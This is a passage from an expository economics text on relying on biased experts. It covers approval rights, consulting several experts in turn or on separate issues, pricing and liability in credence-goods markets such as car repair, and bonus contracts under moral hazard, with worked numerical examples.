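- t = 3/(4 + b)
- reviewer's gain = 0.4(1 − t²) − 1.2(1 − t)²

| Bias b | Lowest score she recommends | Good projects accepted, of 40 | Bad projects accepted, of 60 | Chance that a recommended project is good | Reviewer's gain per project |
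|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 3.75 | 82% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 25.6 | 9.6 | 73% | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 30 | 15 | 67% | 0 |

At a bias of 1, the expert recommends some projects with only an even chance of success, which the reviewer would refuse if he could identify them. But she says "accept" for every project she likes, and 73% of them are good, so he approves them all. At a bias of 2, the share of good projects falls to ⅔, and he is barely willing to approve her recommendations. With any larger bias, he rejects every project, whatever she says.

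Up to a bias of 2, the reviewer accepts exactly the projects the expert would have accepted if she had decided alone. His right to refuse changes nothing because he has no information that would help him choose among the projects she recommends. Above 2, the right protects him. He would lose about 0.18 per project if an expert with a bias of 5 decided alone, and he avoids that loss by refusing everything. But he then gains nothing from her advice, even though she still knows a great deal about which projects are good. She would be better off too if she could commit to recommending projects as an expert with a bias of 2 does, since he would then accept them.

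In Dessein's model, delegation beats advice when the expert's bias is small, but here, where the reviewer can only accept or reject, the two are equal. A principal who can choose any number corrects the expert's advice for bias, which leads the expert to be vaguer. A reviewer who can only accept or reject cannot make a partial correction. The expert needs only two messages, and if the reviewer follows them, she has no reason to distort her advice. The reviewer avoids the loss of information that correcting for bias causes, but his decisions reflect the expert's bias.

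Whether the reviewer should follow the expert also depends on his starting opinion. If 70% of projects were good, he would accept them all without advice and gain 0.10 per project. Following an expert with a bias of 5 would raise his gain to about 0.23, because she would advise against only the least promising projects. With that starting opinion, he should follow an expert however biased she is.

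The approval right becomes more useful when the reviewer has information of his own. Suppose again that 40% of projects are good, and that the reviewer sees a separate score as accurate as the expert's. He would gain 0.10 by using only his own score, the same as he would gain from an unbiased expert's advice without a score. If an expert with a bias of 1 also tells him yes or no, his gain rises to about 0.14. He rejects a project if his score is below 0.62, accepts it if his score is above 0.95, and follows her advice in between. He still gains about 0.126 if her bias is 2, which made her advice worthless to a reviewer with no score of his own.

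The expert recommends projects more readily when the reviewer is informed. With a bias of 1, she recommends any project she scores above about 0.29, rather than 0.60. Her advice affects the decision only when his own score is fairly good, so she can assume the project has something in its favour. He responds by relying on her less. Her advice remains useful at every bias, but this depends on the assumption that scores near 0 or 1 are almost conclusive. If even the best evidence left real doubt, advice from a sufficiently biased expert would again be useless.

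The way the reviewer and the expert combine their information also matters. Garfagnini and colleagues show that the reviewer would do worse if a project needed a yes vote from both him and the expert. Her vote would then count even when his own score was very high, which would make her more lenient still. He would do no better by looking at his score and then deciding whether to delegate. That arrangement would be worse for him than taking her advice if she could grade projects more finely than yes or no.

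Garfagnini and colleagues also find, in a simplified version of the model, that the reviewer gains by committing in advance to ignore some of his own information, because the expert then applies a higher standard. But the reviewer should never commit to ignoring all of it, so unconditional delegation is never his best choice if he has any information of his own.

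## Theory of consulting several biased experts

A patient who distrusts his urologist can ask a second doctor. Suppose both doctors know the state θ exactly, both want somewhat more aggressive treatment than he does, and each reports to him without hearing the other's report. If he always acts on the lower report, neither doctor gains by lying when the other is honest. An inflated report changes nothing, because the honest one is lower, and an understated report moves the treatment further from what the doctor wants. He learns the state exactly, which he would not have learned from a single biased expert.

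Krishna and Morgan describe this scheme and show that it fails when the experts speak in turn. The first doctor exaggerates slightly. The second has heard her and also wants more treatment, so he repeats the exaggeration instead of correcting it. They prove that two experts heard in turn never reveal every state, whichever way each is biased. Whether a second expert still helps depends on the direction of his bias.

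### Experts heard in turn

In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, both experts are biased upwards, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. The less biased expert speaks first.

| Who advises | Boundaries between intervals | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less biased expert alone | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 |
| More biased expert alone | 0.278 | 0.0332 |
| Both, each unaware of the other | 0.1, 0.278, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0081 |
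| Both, aware of each other, with both influencing the decision | 0.014, 0.128, 0.342 | 0.0247 |

If neither expert knew about the other, the principal could combine their reports and gain a little. When they know about each other, using both reports triples his loss. The less biased expert would like to separate states below 0.6, which lead to the action 0.45, from states above it, which lead to 0.8. But in a state just below 0.6, the more biased expert wants about 0.71, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.45, so she would send a report that leads to 0.8. The boundary has to fall to 0.342, where the more biased expert is indifferent between the actions on either side, and this lowers the boundaries below it too.

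The principal can avoid the damage by ignoring the more biased expert, and Krishna and Morgan show that he can't do better. They compare this result to Gresham's law, because bad advice drives out good. Their proof covers equilibria in which a higher state never leads to a lower action.

Experts with opposite biases can help a patient a great deal. Suppose a family doctor wants less treatment than the patient would, and a urologist with a bias of 0.1 wants more. The family doctor speaks first, and the patient follows that advice unless the urologist recommends a treatment level at least 0.2 higher, in which case the patient follows the urologist.

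Suppose the state is 0.4. If the family doctor reports 0.4, the urologist, who wants 0.5, can either agree or push the treatment up to 0.6. Both are 0.1 from what she wants, so she has no reason to object and agrees. If he reports 0.35 instead, she can push the treatment up to 0.55, which she prefers to 0.35. The family doctor then ends up with more treatment than if he had told the truth, so he reports honestly. Because the urologist never objects in equilibrium, the patient never sees anything that contradicts his belief that an objection would be justified.

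The scheme fails for states above 0.8, where objecting would mean proposing a level above 1. The patient would never accept that, because no state justifies it. So the family doctor sends the same message for all states between 0.8 and 1, and the patient chooses 0.9. In general, the unrevealed interval has length 2b, where b is the urologist's bias, and the patient's expected loss is (2b)³/12.

| Urologist's bias | Loss with her advice alone | Loss if she decides, with the best cap | Loss with the family doctor speaking first |
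|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0023 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0087 | 0.0007 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0293 | 0.0053 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0540 | 0.0180 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0747 | 0.0427 |

The family doctor's bias does not appear in the formula. It can be any size, because he fears the urologist's objection more than he dislikes the truth. The urologist, who speaks last, must be more moderate. Krishna and Morgan call an expert with a bias of ½ or more an extremist, because such an expert prefers one end of the range in every state. If the family doctor's bias is −½ and the urologist's is ⅓, the patient would learn nothing from either alone. If he consults both and the family doctor speaks first, he learns the exact state whenever it lies in the lowest third of the range, but if the urologist speaks first, he learns nothing. The patient also learns nothing from two extremists in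 either order, which Krishna and Morgan call the crossfire effect.

In the published version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan also allow rebuttals and find that an extended debate between opposed experts can reveal every state. The example suggests that this works because each expert can check the other. The top of the range stays unclear if only the urologist checks the family doctor, and the bottom stays unclear if only the family doctor checks the urologist.

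### Several issues at once

Most decisions involve more than one quantity. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that in such decisions two experts can reveal everything they know, even if both are extremely biased. The principal asks each expert only about the direction in which that expert's interests match the principal's.

Suppose a patient must choose an amount of surgery and an amount of radiation. Each combination is a point on a map, with more surgery to the east and more radiation to the north. The urologist wants more surgery than is best for the patient but has no bias about radiation, so her favourite point lies due east of the patient's best point. The radiation oncologist's favourite lies due north of it. The patient takes the amount of radiation from the urologist's report and the amount of surgery from the oncologist's. If the oncologist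 is honest, the urologist can move the outcome only north or south of the patient's best point. Any such move takes it further from her favourite, however far east that is, so she tells the truth. The oncologist is honest for the same reason.

The biases need not line up with the issues. Suppose the urologist wants 2 units more surgery than the patient would and 1 unit more radiation, while the oncologist wants 1 unit more surgery and 2 more radiation. Consider swaps that add one unit of surgery and remove two of radiation. After t of these swaps, the urologist's loss is

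- (2 − t)² + (1 + 2t)² = 5 + 5t²

which is smallest when t is 0. The patient can therefore trust her about how many of these swaps to make. He can trust the oncologist about swaps that add two units of surgery and remove one of radiation. Combining the two kinds of swap can produce any treatment, so the two reports together tell him everything, even though both doctors want more of both treatments. The method fails only if the biases lie along a single line.

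Asking two experts about different issues also tolerates mistakes better than asking both about a single issue, because their reports cannot conflict. Battaglini shows that two experts with opposite biases, reporting simultaneously on one issue, can reveal every state if their biases add up to no more than half the range of states. But the principal must respond to conflicting reports in contrived ways, and the scheme fails if there is even a tiny chance that an expert has misread the state.

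The method requires each expert to know about matters in which she has no stake, so the urologist has to know how much radiation is right. Battaglini's motivating case shows how unnatural this can be. When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, and opponents talked about unemployment in the car industry. Each side spoke mainly about the issue on which it was most biased. In Battaglini's equilibrium, the House would instead have consulted each side about the other issue. In a laboratory test of the model, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions* found that senders revealed nearly enough information, but receivers had trouble when they needed to combine it across issues.

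### Limited choices, uncertain biases and mistakes

Battaglini's construction assumes that the state can be any point on an unbounded plane. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, instead consider a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst favours education and a right-wing analyst the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and spend the rest on healthcare.

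Suppose the right shares are 30% for education, 50% for the military and 20% for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 60%, that figure and the 50% reported for the military add up to 110%. The policymaker knows that somebody has misreported but not who, and must choose a budget that rewards neither analyst. Ambrus and Takahashi show that such a budget always exists when the biases are small relative to the range of possible states. When the biases are very large, it exists only if some policy is the worst one for both experts. In this example, that policy is to spend everything on healthcare. If the range of policies has a smooth edge, like a disc, there is no shared worst policy unless both experts lean in exactly the same direction.

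It would be absurd to spend the whole budget on healthcare because two analysts disagree by a percentage point. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, look for responses in which small disagreements have small consequences. They also let the experts' biases be private and possibly very large. They find that if any equilibrium reveals everything under these conditions, then so does one in which small disagreements have small consequences. That equilibrium uses the "min rule", which extends the idea of acting on the lower of two reports. In the budget example, each analyst reports all the shares. The policymaker gives education and the military the smaller of the two figures reported for each, and puts the remainder into healthcare. If one analyst reports 30% for education and 50% for the military, and the other reports 32%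 and 49%, then education gets 30%, the military gets 49% and healthcare gets 21%.

Meyer and colleagues show that when the policymaker is unsure which way the experts lean, full revelation is possible only if it is achievable for every pair of leanings they might have, which is a demanding condition. If the left-wing analyst might want to move money from the military equally to education and healthcare, her aim could be the exact opposite of the right-wing analyst's. A threat to spend more on healthcare would then no longer deter her, and the policymaker could not count on learning everything.

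Experts also make mistakes. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, return to a single issue and suppose that each expert usually sees the state exactly but occasionally sees a random number instead. They divide the range of states into many small cells and give each cell a two-digit label. One expert reports the first digit and the other reports the second. Ambrus and Lu arrange the labels so that cells sharing a digit are far apart, because with ordinary numbering the expert reporting the second digit could move the action to the next cell by changing it.

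For example, 100 cells of width 0.01 can have two-digit labels arranged so that changing either digit moves the action by at least 0.09. An expert with a bias of up to 0.04, in either direction, would rather tell the truth than move the action that far. If neither expert makes a mistake, the principal's expected loss is below 0.00001, compared with 0.0016 if he delegates to an expert with a bias of 0.04. A mistake can move the action far from the right one, so the method works well only when mistakes are rare. With a range this size, it also fails for larger biases, but a wider range would accommodate them.

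The code doesn't work when each expert always sees the state with a small error, because an expert near the edge of a cell can't tell which cell the other expert has in mind. Ambrus and Lu solve this problem in some cases by adding an impartial mediator, or an extra round in which one expert announces where the cell boundaries will be. They conclude that if the range is large enough, consulting several experts can be better than delegating to any of them. The scheme takes a great deal of coordination because the digits don't correspond to any natural division of the subject, so Ambrus and Lu present it as something a policymaker could propose.

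### Competition with evidence

Disagreement between experts is easier to use when they can prove what they know. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They find that a sophisticated principal who knows what evidence exists and what the expert wants may not need competition, because he can treat silence as bad news, as Grossman's apple buyers do. If the principal is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition can make up for this when the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed, but it is not enough in general.

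A naive patient, who draws no conclusion from silence, starts with some treatment level in mind and changes it only when someone proves it wrong. The urologist gains by proving the true state if that level is too low, and a family doctor who leans the other way gains by proving it if the level is too high. The patient therefore ends up with the right treatment, even if both doctors are extremists, who could tell him nothing through cheap talk. Two urologists would correct him only when his level was too low or far too high. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition is that in every state at least one expert wants that state to be known.

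Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask whether a principal who needs evidence on both sides of a question should pay one neutral investigator to look for all of it or two advocates to look for one side each. They assume the principal can tie pay only to the final decision. The difficulty with a neutral investigator is that evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other.

Suppose that investigating a side costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding evidence for it. The principal departs from the status quo only when he has evidence for one side alone. If he pays a single investigator for any departure, investigating one side gives her a 30% chance of being paid, and investigating both gives her 42%. The second investigation adds only 12 percentage points, so she will not do it for less than about 8.33 per departure. At that rate, her expected pay is 3.5 for work that costs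 her 2. The 1.5 she earns above her costs is an agency rent, which she gets because the principal cannot observe her effort.

If there are two advocates, each is paid only if her own side wins, which happens 21% of the time if both investigate. A payment of about 4.76 is enough to get each to investigate, and together they cost the principal 2 on average, with no rent. The neutral investigator could also spoil the decision by hiding one of two findings that cancel out. An advocate will also hide evidence against her own side, but her opponent is looking for it. If the opponent has missed it, the principal may be misled, so advocacy works best when each side is likely to find what the other hides.

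### Shared leanings, shared sources and collusion

When experts' biases are nearly the same, most of these schemes become much less useful. Consulting two urologists in turn is no better than consulting only the less biased one. With several issues, Battaglini's method still works in principle if the biases point in even slightly different directions. But the patient must then reconstruct the state from two nearly identical measurements, so small independent errors in the doctors' readings can cause large errors in his estimate.

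The experts must also have separate access to the facts. The urologist can object to the family doctor's understatement only because she has seen the biopsy herself. If she knew only what he had told her, her agreement would add nothing. If both rely on the same faulty scan, they can honestly agree on the wrong treatment, since every scheme described here extracts only what the experts believe. To isolate the effect of playing one expert against the other, Krishna and Morgan assume that both know everything. Where experts know different things, a second one may be worth consulting for what she knows, even if she has the same bias as the first.

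The simple rule of acting on the lower report is the most vulnerable to collusion. Battaglini points out that experts with similar biases could agree beforehand to shade their reports in the direction they both favour. If their biases are 0.05 and 0.1, both can overstate the state by 0.05. The less biased expert then gets exactly what she wants. The other cannot raise the action alone and does not want to lower it, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. The principal loses 0.0025, the same as if he had delegated to the less biased expert, and still much less than if he had relied on her advice alone.

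Experts with opposing biases on a single issue have less to agree on, because any shift away from the truth that pleases one displeases the other. A payment between them can make such a shift worthwhile for both. If a urologist with a bias of 0.2 pays a family doctor with a bias of −0.1 to let the treatment rise by 0.05, their combined loss falls from 0.05 to 0.045, and the payment can divide the gain of 0.005 between them.

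When a decision involves several issues, even unpaid experts may both gain from a deal with each other. In the earlier example, the urologist wants b more surgery and the oncologist wants b more radiation. If both are honest, each loses b². If the urologist overstates the radiation needed by b/2 and the oncologist overstates the surgery by b/2, each loses only b²/2, but the patient is worse off. However, if the urologist expects the oncologist to keep the deal, she can cut her loss to b²/4 by reporting the radiation honestly, which leaves him worse off than if they had never agreed. Battaglini proves that, with squared losses, no such agreement between the experts is self-enforcing. The result covers only agreements that nobody can enforce, whereas two doctors who refer patients to each other every week can punish a broken promise by ending the referrals.

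## Theory of experts who both diagnose and treat

In the models so far, the expert's bias is a given that the principal has to work around. When the expert also sells the treatment she recommends, much of her bias comes from prices, and different prices can remove it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for such services. Dulleck and Kerschbamer later built a simple model that reproduces most of the theory's results by dropping one assumption at a time.

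Suppose a driver's car has broken down. The fault is equally likely to be small or large, and only a mechanic can tell which. A small repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only a small fault. A large repair costs the mechanic 6 and fixes either. The car is worth 10 to the driver if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) used these numbers in a laboratory test with 936 participants, reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

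If the mechanic undertreats a large fault, the driver goes without a working car, although the right repair would have cost only 4 more. If she overtreats a small fault, she wastes 4. Overcharging only moves money from him to her, but drivers who fear it may put off repairs they need.

Each mechanic posts a price for each of the two repairs before seeing the car. The driver knows the prices and what each repair costs the mechanic, chooses a mechanic, and accepts whatever repair the mechanic recommends. Prices are whole numbers, so competition usually stops pushing them down when mechanics earn about 1 per car.

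### Prices that make honesty costless

Suppose first that the mechanic is not liable for leaving the car broken and that the driver cannot verify which repair she did. She always does the small repair and charges for the large one. Drivers expect this, so they will pay no more than 5 for an even chance of a working car. Competition brings the price down to 3, and a driver expects to gain 2. If nine faults in ten were large, the small repair would be worth only 1 on average, which is less than it costs, so no repairs would be sold.

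Now suppose the driver can verify the repair. The mechanic can no longer overcharge, but she will do whichever repair earns her more, whether or not the car needs it. The table shows what happens if the driver pays 3 for the small repair, which gives the mechanic a profit of 1.

| Price of large repair | Profit on large repair | What the mechanic does | Driver's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Always the small repair | 2 |
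| 7 | 1 | The repair the car needs | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | Always the large repair | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | Always the large repair | 1 |

At prices of 3 and 7, the mechanic earns the same from either repair, so she has no reason to lie. The driver pays 5 on average for a car worth 10.

Mechanics also gain from posting prices that earn them the same profit on either repair. A mechanic who charges 3 for a small repair and 8 for a large one earns 2 per car and leaves the driver 2. If she charged 5 and 9 instead, each would get 3, because she would no longer do large repairs on cars with small faults. Even a monopolist would choose equal profits, though she would raise both prices until the driver gained nothing.

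The driver doesn't need to understand engines for this to work, but he does need to know what each repair costs the mechanic, so that he can check whether she gains more from one diagnosis than from the other. If she doesn't, her bias is zero and he can believe her. More generally, a client who can't check an expert's answer can instead make her indifferent between the possible answers.

Under liability, the mechanic must get the car running, but the driver again can't see what she does. She does the cheapest repair that works and charges the higher of her two prices. Drivers therefore look only at the higher price, and competition brings it down to 5. She earns 3 on a small fault and loses 1 on a large one, while the driver expects to gain 5, as he does with verifiability. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which studies language models as sellers, derives the same prices.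 The mechanic technically overcharges every driver with a small fault, but drivers allow for this in advance.

When both protections hold, the prices no longer have to be exactly right. At prices of 4 and 6, for example, the mechanic earns 2 on a small repair and nothing on a large one. She prefers the small repair whenever it is enough, and liability forces her to do the large one when it isn't.

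### What the result depends on

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that posted prices solve the problem at no cost if buyers are alike, buyers stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, and either experts are liable for insufficient treatment or buyers can verify which treatment they received.

| Condition | What it means | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | Buyers have the same chance of a large problem and value a solution equally | A seller with market power may turn some buyers away or give them the wrong treatment |
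| Commitment | The buyer accepts treatment from the expert who made the diagnosis | Buyers may pay for repeated diagnoses, and experts may overcharge, if buyers also cannot verify treatments |
| Liability | The expert cannot leave the problem unsolved | Experts undertreat if buyers also cannot verify treatments |
| Verifiability | The expert cannot bill for a treatment she did not provide | Experts undertreat if they also face no liability |

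Differences between buyers can lead an expert to sell unnecessary repairs. Suppose the only mechanic in town has two kinds of customer. Half have a 10% chance of a large fault, and half have a 90% chance. She can't tell them apart, but they can verify her repairs. She could earn 4.4 per car by diagnosing everybody honestly at prices they would all accept. She earns more, an average of 5.8 per car, by adding a profit of 7.6 to each honest repair, which only the low-risk drivers will pay, and offering the others a large repair for 10 without a diagnosis. But one in ten of the high-risk drivers then gets a large repair he didn't need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in computer retailing, where warehouses sell a few models cheaply and specialist dealers offer advice.

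Equal profits are also a fragile safeguard, because they give the expert no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that she then provides what the buyer needs, and slight guilt about cheating would be enough to make her do so. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, point out that a slight wish to see buyers do badly would have the opposite effect. Liability works with either kind of seller.

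A similar problem arises when customers don't know an expert's costs. If a mechanic can get engines cheaply, so that a large repair costs her only 5, prices of 3 and 7 give her a reason to replace every engine. Liability does not fully solve this. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023) study an expert whose cost of solving a large problem may be high or low. With liability alone, some large problems go unsolved. When verifiability is added, experts sometimes overtreat small problems.

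Buyers may also object to the prices that would keep an expert honest. A mechanic with spare time would have to make as much profit from replacing a fuse as from replacing an engine, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect that most drivers would resent that margin. A mechanic with more work than she can handle only needs to earn the same per hour on every job, which a uniform hourly rate achieves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore suggest choosing an expert with a long queue.

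Liability is hard to enforce in medicine because treatments can fail even when the doctor chose well, and a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain. Equal profits from monitoring and surgery might help the man with prostate cancer. His urologist would then have no financial reason to prefer surgery, though her other reasons would remain.

### Second opinions

Under liability alone, drivers with small faults subsidize those with large ones, because everybody pays 5. Suppose one garage offers small repairs for 3 and prices large repairs too high for anyone to pay. Drivers go there first, and those with large faults move on to the other garages. These garages now see only large faults, lose 1 on each, and have to raise their price to 7. Wolinsky's *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993) showed that customers' search for further opinions can lead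 experts to specialize in this way. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version, the garages in this example can specialize if a second diagnosis costs less than 2.

The cheap garage diagnoses honestly because liability stops it from doing a small repair on a large fault, and it would lose the customer if it called a small fault large. But drivers still pay 5 on average for repairs, and half of them now pay for two diagnoses. If drivers could verify the repairs, garages could keep each price close to the cost of that repair, and drivers would have no reason to go to another garage.

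Experts specialize only if they are free to set their prices. Suppose a regulator fixes the prices at 4 and 6, mechanics are liable, drivers can't verify repairs, and a second diagnosis costs ⅓. A mechanic earns 2 by admitting that a fault is small and 4 if she calls it large and the driver accepts. In one equilibrium, mechanics call half of all small faults large. A driver who is told his fault is large then has a one-in-three chance that it is really small. If it is, a second mechanic would admit it half the time, saving him 2. His expected saving from a second diagnosis is therefore ⅓, which equals its cost, so he is indifferent between accepting the first diagnosis and visiting a second mechanic. If a third of drivers accept the first such diagnosis and the rest visit a second mechanic and accept whatever she recommends, a false claim succeeds half the time. A mechanic who sees a small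 fault then earns 2 on average whether she lies or not.

There are two other equilibria at the same prices. In one, mechanics misreport only a third of small faults. In the other, they misreport all of them, and nobody seeks a second opinion because it would be useless. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe the same pattern in a model by Sülzle and Wambach. Second opinions can't eliminate overcharging here, because drivers would stop paying for them if mechanics were always honest. Making second opinions cheaper reduces lying in the equilibrium where mechanics misreport a third of small faults, but increases it in the one where they misreport half.

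Second opinions can even make experts less informative. In a model by Alger and Salanié that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss, experts recommend the large treatment to everybody so that buyers with small problems don't learn that their problems are small and shop around for a cheap treatment.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

A mechanic who diagnoses faults for a fixed fee and does no repairs earns the same whatever the diagnosis and however much the repairs cost. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer trace the idea of separating diagnosis from treatment to Darby and Karni. It suits medicines, because one person can easily prescribe a drug and another sell it. It suits surgery and engine repairs less well, because the second expert may have to open up the patient or the engine again. It also fails if the repairer secretly pays whoever makes the diagnosis for referrals.

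However, a fixed fee gives the diagnostician no reason to look carefully. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), buyers cannot observe how much effort experts put into a diagnosis. They can check a diagnosis by looking for two experts who agree, because there are so many possible treatments that careless guesses would never match. But if every expert were careful, nobody would pay for a second opinion, and the experts would lose their reason to take care. Price competition makes the problem worse, and the market does worse than it could even if effort remained unobservable.

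Bester and Dahm, whose work Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe, found a way to reward careful diagnosis by separating it from repair. Suppose the driver pays 5 for a small repair whether or not it works. The diagnostician receives 2 if the driver reports success and 1 if he reports failure, and the repairer receives the remaining 3 or 4. The driver has no reason to misreport because he pays the same either way. The diagnostician earns less if she misses a large fault. The repairer earns more if the repair fails, so the arrangement also requires that she can't spoil it on purpose.

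### Monitoring and returning customers

Checking the expert's answers more often may not help the buyer, even if the checks work. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, study a single expert who offers two treatments, sets her own prices and chooses a diagnostic test. With some probability, a monitor forces her to report the result truthfully. Otherwise she can report anything, and the buyer can't tell whether she was monitored. Once monitoring is likely enough, she chooses a fully informative test and raises her prices until the buyer gains nothing from her services. More monitoring then makes her advice more valuable, but she keeps the whole increase. If somebody else sets the prices, the buyer's best possible outcome doesn't depend on monitoring. Total welfare is highest when both treatments earn the expert the same profit and she discloses everything. Simply forcing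 prices down can hurt the buyer, because the expert may then disclose less.

Equal profits on small and large repairs protect the buyer less well when he might come back. Suppose again that drivers can verify repairs but mechanics are not liable, and that a small repair is priced at 3 and a large one at 7. A mechanic who correctly diagnoses a large fault and repairs it earns 1. If she does a small repair first and the driver returns when it fails, she earns 1 on each visit.

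Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Less for More*, analyse this temptation in a market where some experts are always honest and large treatments are more profitable. They find that a dishonest expert may both overtreat small problems and undertreat large ones. The cheap treatment is a "hook" that brings the buyer back to her, because returning costs the buyer less than finding another expert. Giving experts access to buyers' diagnosis histories reduces undertreatment, but improving experts' diagnostic skill can increase it. Buyers can also be worse off when a larger share of experts are honest, because they then accept recommendations more readily and dishonest experts have more to gain from cheating them.

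## Theory of paying experts by results

Equal profits on every treatment can keep an expert honest, but they give her no reason to work carefully. A patient might therefore offer his urologist a bonus for a successful treatment. Economists call this problem of hidden effort moral hazard, and such a bonus is the standard remedy. Its cost depends on how often careless work produces results that look just as good.

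### The smallest bonus that pays for care

Suppose careful work costs the expert effort worth c, and careless work costs her nothing. The principal sees only whether the job appears to have succeeded, which happens with probability p if she is careful and q if she is careless. He pays her a bonus B for an apparent success and nothing otherwise, because he can't fine her. She expects pB − c from being careful and qB from being careless, so she takes care only if

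- B ≥ c/(p − q)

With the smallest bonus that works, the agency rent she earns above her costs is

- agency rent = qc/(p − q)

The principal has to leave the expert as much as she would expect to earn by being careless, because she could collect that amount without doing the work.

Suppose careful work costs the expert 1 in effort and succeeds 80% of the time, while careless work succeeds 50% of the time. The bonus for success must then be at least about 3.3 to make careful work worth her while. At that bonus she expects to receive 2.7, of which 1.7 is rent, meaning pay beyond the cost of her effort. If some failures of careless work go unnoticed, so that it appears to succeed 70% of the time, the minimum bonus rises to 10 and the rent to 7, although the job and the effort are the same.

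| How often careless work looks successful | Smallest bonus | Expert's expected pay | Agency rent | Value of a success above which the bonus is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 13.3 |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 7 | 26.7 |
| 75% | 20 | 16 | 15 | 53.3 |
| 79% | 100 | 80 | 79 | 266.7 |

Careful work by the expert makes a real success 30 percentage points more likely. If a success is worth 20 to the principal, her care is worth 6 to him and costs her 1. He will pay for care if careless work looks successful 60% of the time. If it looks successful 70% of the time, he would have to pay 8 to get careful work, so he offers no bonus and accepts careless work. The expert then earns no rent, but the principal loses the benefit of her care, so agency rents can understate the harm.

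If careless work looked successful 80% of the time, no bonus would be large enough to motivate careful work. More generally, Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991 that pay for results can't get an agent to take an action if she could produce the same pattern of results with less effort, either by taking a different action or by choosing at random among other actions (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, 2026).

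Fines would remove the rent. If the expert received about 1.7 for a success and paid about 1.7 for a failure, succeeding would still leave her 3.3 better off than failing, but her expected pay would be only 1, which just covers her effort. If careless work looked successful 70% of the time, she would have to receive 3 for a success and pay 7 for a failure. Many experts can't afford such a fine, and those who dislike risk would want extra pay for bearing it. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) therefore treats rents and risk as separate costs of providing incentives.

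Competition between experts doesn't necessarily remove the rent either. In the first case, a rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 2, but the principal should refuse, because the rival would then do better by being careless. He gains from competition if he can find an expert who is easier to motivate. In *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*, Biais and Landier (2018) model successive generations of managers who choose how complex their skills will be. Complex tasks bring larger rents, so managers prefer complex skills. Competition from older managers restrains them only partly, and complexity and rents gradually rise.

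Adding a second expert can make the first one harder to motivate. Dütting and colleagues show that when several people work towards one result, each needs a bonus equal to the cost of her effort divided by the amount it raises the chance of success when the others are also working. Suppose effort costs each expert 1, and the chance of success is 80% with one careful expert and 90% with two. With two experts, each one's effort adds only 10 percentage points, so each needs a bonus of 10, and the principal expects to pay 18 in total, compared with 2.7 for one expert.

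### What the principal has to know

The bonus formula assumes that the principal knows every way in which the expert might do the job. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, an agent can be idle, which produces nothing, or use one of two methods:

- An ordinary method costs her 1 and is equally likely to produce a result worth 1 or 7.
- A thorough method costs her 2 and produces 7 five times in six, and otherwise 1.

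The best contract pays the expert 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing for any other result. She works thoroughly, and the principal gains 3.5 on average. If he instead paid her half the value of whatever she produced, he would gain 3.

Now suppose she also has a shortcut he doesn't know about, which costs her nothing and produces 7 with probability 17% and otherwise nothing. Under the "best" contract, she expects 0.51 from the shortcut and 0.50 from thorough work, so she takes the shortcut and his gain falls to 0.68. Under the half share, she expects 0.6 from the shortcut and 1 from thorough work, so she does the thorough work and he still gains 3.

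Carroll proved in 2015 that paying the agent a fixed share of the result gives the principal the best guarantee when he knows only some of her possible actions. Suppose they split the result equally, and he knows that one method would leave her a gain of 1 after her costs. She will switch to another method only if it leaves her at least as much, so her half of the result must be worth at least 1. His half is worth the same, so he also gets at least 1.

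This protection works only if he can measure and divide the true value of the result. A patient can't give his urologist half of his recovery, and splitting a result that only looks valuable doesn't guarantee the patient anything.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the principal can measure only part of what he wants. Their first example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the tests covered. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

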